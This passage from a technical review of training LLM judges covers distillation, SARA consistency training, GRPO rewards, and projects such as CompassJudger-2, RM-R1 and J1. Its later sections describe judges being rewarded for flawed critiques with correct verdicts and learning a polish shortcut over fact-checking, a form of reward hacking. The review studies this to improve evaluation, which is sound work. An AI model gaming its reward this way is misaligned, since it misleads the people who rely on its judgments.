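| Qwen3-14B | 76.8% → 90.0% | 87.4% → 90.3% | 79.5% → 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.0% → 88.0% | 88.7% → 88.1% | 81.5% → 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% → 85.3% | 73.3% → 83.0% | 72.6% → 75.5% |

Consistency improved in seven of eight cases. The paper concludes that the training also preserved quality, yet Qwen3-8B's agreement with GPT-4.1 fell by four points. Before training, it had agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it judged the rubrics together (77.3%) than separately (72.9%). SARA uses the separate verdicts as the standard, so it trained Qwen3-8B towards the verdicts that agreed less with GPT-4.1. The paper acknowledges that separate verdicts can be wrong and that related rubrics sometimes provide useful context.

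SARA also compares its method directly with ordinary fine-tuning. A Qwen3-14B judge fine-tuned on its own separate assessments, joined into one text, became about as consistent as the SARA judge (90.9% against 90.0% on ResearchQA). But its joint verdicts matched the original model's less often, 77.7% of the time against 80.6% for the SARA judge.

### Does it reduce inherited bias?

None of the three projects measured inherited bias. Su and colleagues expect it. They write that a student "inevitably absorbs the biases of its teachers" and copies a teacher that is confidently wrong. They randomised the order of the answers, but this mainly protects the specialists, which learned from correct labels. If a specialist still favoured the first answer, it would do so in every critique it scored, and the student would learn the same bias.

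Experiments on other tasks suggest that whether on-policy distillation passes on a teacher's habit depends on whether the student already has it. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to sometimes leave out the last item when scoring a list of eight. The teachers did this in about 20% of their lists, while the students almost never did before distillation. When a Qwen3 student trained on the teacher's text, its error rate rose by 19.8 points. With on-policy distillation, it rose by 13.4 points under forward KL and by less than 0.05 points under reverse KL, which RM-OPD and Hong and colleagues use.

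The difference arises because reverse KL pushes the student towards a word in proportion to the student's own probability for that word. If the student makes an error 0.07% of the time and the teacher 20%, the push towards the error is about 50 times weaker than under forward KL. Li, Jiang and colleagues caution that this predicts the direction of the change but not its speed. With five times as much training, three of eight Qwen3 students did acquire the error. Students that already made it in as few as 0.11% of their lists learned it quickly, reaching at least half the teacher's rate.

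Students also seem slow to pick up a style that is foreign to them. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026), the teacher was instructed to write only in Spanish. The students learned to do this in most set-ups, including reverse KL on the teacher's text, but not with reverse KL on their own text.

A judge's preference for long or polished answers is different, because the base models usually have it already. On-policy distillation should then move the student towards the teacher's level of bias, which helps only if the teacher is less biased. The criteria given to the teachers in RM-OPD may help, since they rule out rewarding length or a confident tone. In self-distillation, teacher and student share any bias that the hint or the single rubric leaves unchanged, so the loss can't correct it. All three projects also start teacher and student from the same weights, the condition under which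 Cloud and colleagues found that traits can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data.

Because training has little effect on words the student rarely writes, a student that almost never checks units will also be slow to learn this from a teacher that often does. If the student notices an error that the teacher misses, the teacher will give the remark a low probability and training will discourage it. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this problem for tasks with checkable answers. It uses the teacher's corrections only when they agree with the known result, so the student doesn't unlearn something it got right.

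## Can rewards from known answers lift a student above its teacher?

In principle, rewarding a student for matching known answers can lift it above its teacher, because the reward doesn't depend on the teacher's opinion. In three 2025 projects that combined a teacher with such rewards, the rewards raised scores by about two points over imitation alone. None of the three scored the teacher on the same tests, so it is unclear whether their students surpassed it.

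### Why imitation keeps a student close to its teacher

Imitation pulls a student towards its teacher's level, because copying the teacher's mistakes also lowers the loss. But the teacher's random errors average out over many records, as the earlier arithmetic on bias showed. Developers can also discard critiques whose verdict contradicts a known label, as Auto-J's developers did.

Filtering out critiques with wrong verdicts also changes the mix of habits the student learns. Suppose a teacher checks the facts in 60% of its critiques and is then right 90% of the time. In the other 40% it judges by polish and is right 40% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. After filtering, 77% of the remaining critiques check the facts. A student that copies this mix, and is as accurate with each habit as the teacher, is right 79% of the time.

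If the student now writes its own critiques and the developers filter them, accuracy reaches 84% in the next round. With further rounds it approaches 90%, the accuracy of the better habit. Reinforcement learning works much like this repeated selection. It favours what the student already does some of the time, but it is poor at supplying a fact that appears in none of its critiques.

### Imitate first, then practise for rewards

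A two-stage recipe became common in 2025. The student first imitates a teacher's written reasoning, then writes its own critiques and receives a reward when the verdict matches a known label. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of model judges, lists several projects that train on known labels, some with rewards and others with DPO or distillation.

Most of these projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. In the example of the seasons, the input is the question with two answers, and the label says that the answer about the Earth's tilt is better. One training step then goes as follows:

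1. The student writes eight critiques of the pair, each ending in a verdict.
2. A program gives each critique a reward r of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε), where r̄ is the average reward of the eight, s is their standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to make critiques with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

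The fourth step maximises

(1/8) Σᵢ min[ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − c, 1 + c) Aᵢ] − β KL

where ρᵢ is the critique's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and clip keeps that ratio between 1 − c and 1 + c. If c is 0.2, a right critique gets no further push once it has become 20% more probable. The KL term holds the student near the model it was before this stage.

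The size of the push depends on how many of the eight verdicts were right:

| Right verdicts out of 8 | Advantage of a right critique | Advantage of a wrong critique |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Training reinforces a right verdict most strongly when few of the eight critiques of a pair reach it, but the student learns nothing from a pair if all eight are wrong. If only 1% of the student's critiques of a pair are right, a group of eight contains a right one about 8% of the time. One reason to train the student to imitate a teacher first is that the teacher's examples can raise that 1%.

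Every token in the critique gets the same advantage, so if the verdict is right, a false sentence in the middle becomes more probable along with everything else. On-policy distillation instead gives each token its own correction.

### CompassJudger-2

*CompassJudger-2* trains Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to be general judges, using the 72-billion-parameter model of the same family as the teacher.

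#### The data

The training data had four parts:

- **Public judgments.** The team divided existing judge datasets at October 2024. Many of the older judgments came from models such as ChatGPT, so the teacher rewrote them, and the team kept only those that agreed with the human labels. For the newer data, they swapped in prompt templates from several well-known benchmarks so that the student would not depend on one wording.
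- **Public preference data.** These datasets have labels but no critiques. The teacher wrote eight judgments of each item, and the team kept the ones that reached the labelled answer.
- **New data.** The teacher marked models' answers to knowledge and maths tests, and the team discarded marks that contradicted the answer key. The teacher also compared pairs of chat answers in contrasting styles, according to a stated style requirement. The paper describes no check on these choices.
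- **General instructions.** The team took these from the data for CompassJudger-1, the previous version, to preserve the student's other abilities.

The teacher had to state what the user wants, then the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, then its reasoning, and finally its choice.

#### The reward

The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The paper derives its loss from the formula for reinforcement learning, but the student never practises on its own critiques. The team used the teacher's filtered judgments in their place and added a term to the ordinary imitation loss at the position of the verdict:

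max(0, γ − log p(right) + log p(wrong))

Here p(right) and p(wrong) are the student's probabilities for the right and the wrong verdict, and γ is 10. If the student gives the right verdict 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, the term is 10 − 0.41 = 9.59. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is still 5.4, and it reaches zero only when the right verdict is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one. So the student keeps learning to be more confident in verdicts it already gets right. This could be a problem for a team that uses the judge's confidence to decide which cases to send to a stronger model.

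#### The results

The table gives scores on four benchmarks. JudgerBenchV2 is the team's own.

| Judge | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 57.14 | 23.23 | 69.03 | 79.69 | 57.27 |
| The same, imitation only | 60.20 | 61.77 | 68.13 | 89.50 | 69.90 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B | 60.52 | 63.06 | 73.90 | 90.96 | 72.11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | 62.97 | 59.84 | 74.99 | 85.61 | 70.85 |
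| CompassJudger-2 32B | 62.21 | 65.48 | 72.98 | 92.62 | 73.32 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompt only | 61.40 | 65.97 | 75.59 | 84.68 | 71.91 |

Imitating filtered judgments produced 85% of the 7B student's gain, and the verdict term produced the rest. About two thirds of the verdict term's contribution came from one benchmark, RMB. The team tried two other forms of the term, and one lowered the average by 0.37 points while the other raised it by 0.07, so the benefit depended on the formula.

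The 7B student's average score is slightly higher than that of Qwen3-235B, a model over 30 times its size, but only because of its RewardBench score. It scores lower than the larger model on the other three tests. The 32B student gained only 2.5 points over its base model and did worse than it on two tests.

JudgerBenchV2's labels are the majority verdicts of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. Two of those three models are also judges in the comparison, so the benchmark favours them.

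The student kept most of its general ability, which the 2023 judges may have lost. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, the 7B student scored 74.49, compared with 73.20 for its base model. RISE-Judge, another judge built on the same base model, fell to 44.18.

#### Revising answers with its critiques

The team also had three models revise their answers to chat benchmarks using critiques from the two 7B judges. Scores are averages out of 100.

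| Model revising its answers | First answers | After RISE-Judge's critiques | After CompassJudger-2's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.35 | 35.52 | 38.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.34 | 48.16 | 52.30 |
| InternLM3-8B | 58.57 | 56.92 | 59.54 |

CompassJudger-2's critiques helped every time, by 1.0 to 3.1 points, while RISE-Judge's made two of the three models worse. The experiment lacks two controls, a revision without a critique and a revision with critiques from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, so part of the gain could come from the second attempt or from the critiquing ability Qwen2.5-7B already had.

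#### A changed judging prompt

To test whether the judges depended on familiar prompts, the team added a few sentences to their instructions, telling them that users like detail and that they should choose the more comprehensive of two correct and complete answers. On RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs, the 32B RISE-Judge's accuracy fell by 10.67%. CompassJudger-2's accuracy changed less, which the team took as a sign of better generalisation.

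RISE-Judge's fall is a real weakness, because the added sentences applied only when both answers were right. CompassJudger-2's stability is harder to interpret, because the labels stayed the same and a judge that ignored the added sentences would look as stable as one that applied them properly. A better test would include pairs of equally correct answers for which those sentences should change the verdict.

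### What RM-R1, Think-RM and J1 took from a teacher

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) told a strong closed model (o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet) which answer was better and asked it to write reasoning for that choice. The students imitated about 8,700 such examples before the reward stage. The verdict came from the label, so the teacher's own errors of judgment could not affect it. However, the teacher's reasoning justifies a choice it did not make, as in the training data for Prometheus 2.

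In *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the teacher was QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons at length. It judged each pair ten times without being told the answer, and the team kept the longest judgment that matched the human label. They dropped a pair if all ten were wrong. About 6,000 examples remained from a dataset of about 10,000 pairs.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used no teacher critiques in *J1*. They built 22,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair worse by design. For chat, a model wrote a distorted version of the user's request and answered that instead, so its answer missed what the user wanted. For maths, the worse answer was wrong.

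The table compares imitation alone with imitation plus rewards. Each row averages a different set of benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a row. The Think-RM averages combine the team's four tests.

| Student | Source of the critiques | Source of the labels | Imitation alone | With rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-2 7B | Qwen2.5-72B, filtered | Human labels and answer keys | 69.9 | 72.1 |
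| RM-R1 32B | o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the label | Existing preference data, including code and maths | 79.2 | 81.2 |
| Think-RM 8B | QwQ-32B, filtered | Human preferences | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| J1 8B and 70B | The student itself | Pairs built with one worse answer | – | – |

The gains are about the same size, but their causes may differ. Chen and colleagues trained their imitation-only student on about 9,000 examples but used the full dataset for the reward stage, so some of RM-R1's two-point gain could come from seeing more data. However, when they fine-tuned the imitation-only student on the full dataset with just the correct verdicts as targets, its average fell to 77.8, which is evidence against that explanation.

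Think-RM's average gain hides large differences between test sets. The rewards added 6.7 points on new pairs from the training dataset, 1.8 on a more varied successor to that dataset, 0.9 on RewardBench and nothing on RM-Bench. The students mostly became better at predicting the choices of the people who had labelled their data. The reward stage also removed much of the wordiness they had learned by imitating QwQ. Their judgments on RM-Bench shrank from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800, although the reward did not depend on length.

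#### How much does the teacher add?

Chen and colleagues also trained a 32B student with rewards and no teacher. Its RewardBench score rose from 85.8 to 89.5, or to 90.8 with a better prompt. Imitation without rewards reached 89.0, and the full recipe, which combines the two, reached 91.4. On this test, rewards alone beat imitation alone, and the full recipe scored 0.6 points above the better rewards-only result. Chen and colleagues conclude in their heading for this result that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, which seems too strong for a gap of that size.

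The teacher helped mainly with ordinary chat. Rewards alone lowered the student's chat accuracy from 95.8 to 92.5 but raised its reasoning accuracy from 86.3 to 94.4. The full recipe brought chat accuracy back to 95.3. Imitation also made training steadier. When a 14B student trained without it, the reward dropped sharply near the end.

J1 supports training judges without a teacher, but less strongly than it appears to. On all six tests that Whitehouse and colleagues report, its 8B and 70B versions beat Llama models of the same size that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On JudgeBench, the 70B version scored 60.0 and the Llama model scored 46.0. The Llama models, however, had learned from 800,000 examples of general reasoning and had no training as judges.

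*J1* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a different project with the same name, reports another benefit of the reward stage. Its 7B judge first learned to imitate filtered examples of reasoning that included reflection. After that stage, more computation per verdict improved its judgments only slightly, as with existing judges. Marked gains from extra computation appeared mainly after the reward stage.

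#### Rewards for consistency

Whitehouse and colleagues tried rewarding the student only when it chose the right answer in both presentation orders. On a set of pairs with checkable answers, the share of pairs where the 8B judge changed its verdict with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, and the share it got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%.

Scoring each answer separately worked better still. The team trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs, rewarding it whenever the better answer got the higher score, so training required no scores from a teacher. The judge scored the better answer higher in 53.8% of pairs and tied on 9.4%.

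#### How large is the noise?

Gains of two points are hard to interpret without knowing how much results vary between training runs. One experiment by Whitehouse and colleagues happens to give a hint. They compared a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict with a penalty of −1. Under the standard GRPO formula the two are nearly equivalent, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale. Yet with the penalty, the 8B judge's score changed from 73.4 to 70.8 on RM-Bench, from 42.0 to 44.9 on JudgeBench and from 48.3 to 42.0 on a test with only 205 pairs. If the team used the standard formula, most of these differences are due to chance. Averages over several benchmarks vary less, but a two-point gain in a single run is still modest evidence.

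### Has any student passed its teacher?

The published tables don't show whether the students surpassed their teachers in the three projects that used them. The CompassJudger-2 team did not score its teacher, Qwen2.5-72B. Their 7B student beat the untrained 32B model of the same family, 72.1 to 70.9, so it plausibly came near the teacher. Chen and colleagues compare RM-R1 with GPT-4o (77.7) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (71.9), both weaker than the models that wrote the reasoning it was trained on. Hong and colleagues did not score their teacher, QwQ-32B.

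Where researchers scored the teacher too, the student scored lower. In the debiasing study of March 2026, the 7B student that learned from DeepSeek-R1 and was then trained with rewards scored about ten points lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the unaltered pairs. J1's 70B version, which had no teacher, beat DeepSeek-R1 on one test of six, RewardBench, by 93.3 to 90.6. The team also used RewardBench to choose which version of the model to keep.

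A student is most likely to surpass its teacher on a narrow task with plentiful, reliable labels. On questions of taste, the labels are people's choices, so a higher score means closer agreement with those people, not necessarily better judgment.

### What the reward leaves unchecked

The reward depends only on the verdict, so training can reinforce a bad critique if its verdict is correct. An example in the CompassJudger-2 paper shows the result. A user asks for a winter poem in which every sentence has exactly five words. The model's poem has five sentences, and four of them have only four words ("Frost paints silent trees"). CompassJudger-2 praises the poem for keeping to the five-word rule and suggests more varied imagery. The two other judges in the example make the same mistake, yet the paper presents these critiques as a demonstration of quality.

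The example that Chen and colleagues showcase has a subtler fault. RM-R1 compares two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease and picks the second, matching the label. It does so partly because the first lists vision loss, which the critique calls untypical. But vision loss is a recognised complication, because sickle cells can block the small blood vessels of the eye. The critique receives the same reward as one that reaches the same verdict for sound reasons.

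With two answers to choose from, a student earns the reward half the time even if its critiques are worthless. Over many pairs, training should favour sound reasoning because it earns the reward more often, but this fails when a shortcut is more reliable than the student's own checking. If picking the more polished answer gives the right verdict on 80% of the training pairs, as in the earlier example, and the student's fact-checking does so on only 70%, training favours the shortcut. Developers can block it by including pairs in which the polished answer loses, as in the debiasing study.

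#### When the labels come from a model

The labels can also be another model's opinions, and the student is rewarded for matching them just as it would be for matching known answers. In *CompassJudger-2*, the teacher's style choices had no outside check, so any mistakes in them would be used in training as correct answers.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, went further and used the judge's own verdicts as the standard. They asked six judges whether a conversation broke any of 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The judges were more lenient when given all the rules together than when given one at a time. For example, when a model had called melatonin generally safe for a ten-year-old, Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when given only the rule against regulated advice, but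 none when given the full set.

The team then trained Gemma-4-31B with GRPO. The reward was the estimated probability that its verdict on the full set of rules matched the one implied by the untrained model's separate checks, where breaking any one rule counts as breaching the set. On new conversations, the share of inconsistent verdicts fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% of those on individual rules, so training had mostly moved the full-set verdicts towards the separate checks, as intended.

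As with SARA, which also took separate verdicts as the standard, better consistency may not mean better accuracy. If each separate check raised a false alarm 2% of the time, independently of the others, 68% of harmless conversations would get at least one false alarm across the 57 rules, and the reward would teach the judge to report a breach in them. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that no correct verdicts exist for these rules, and that training the separate checks to match the verdict on the full set would be equally valid.
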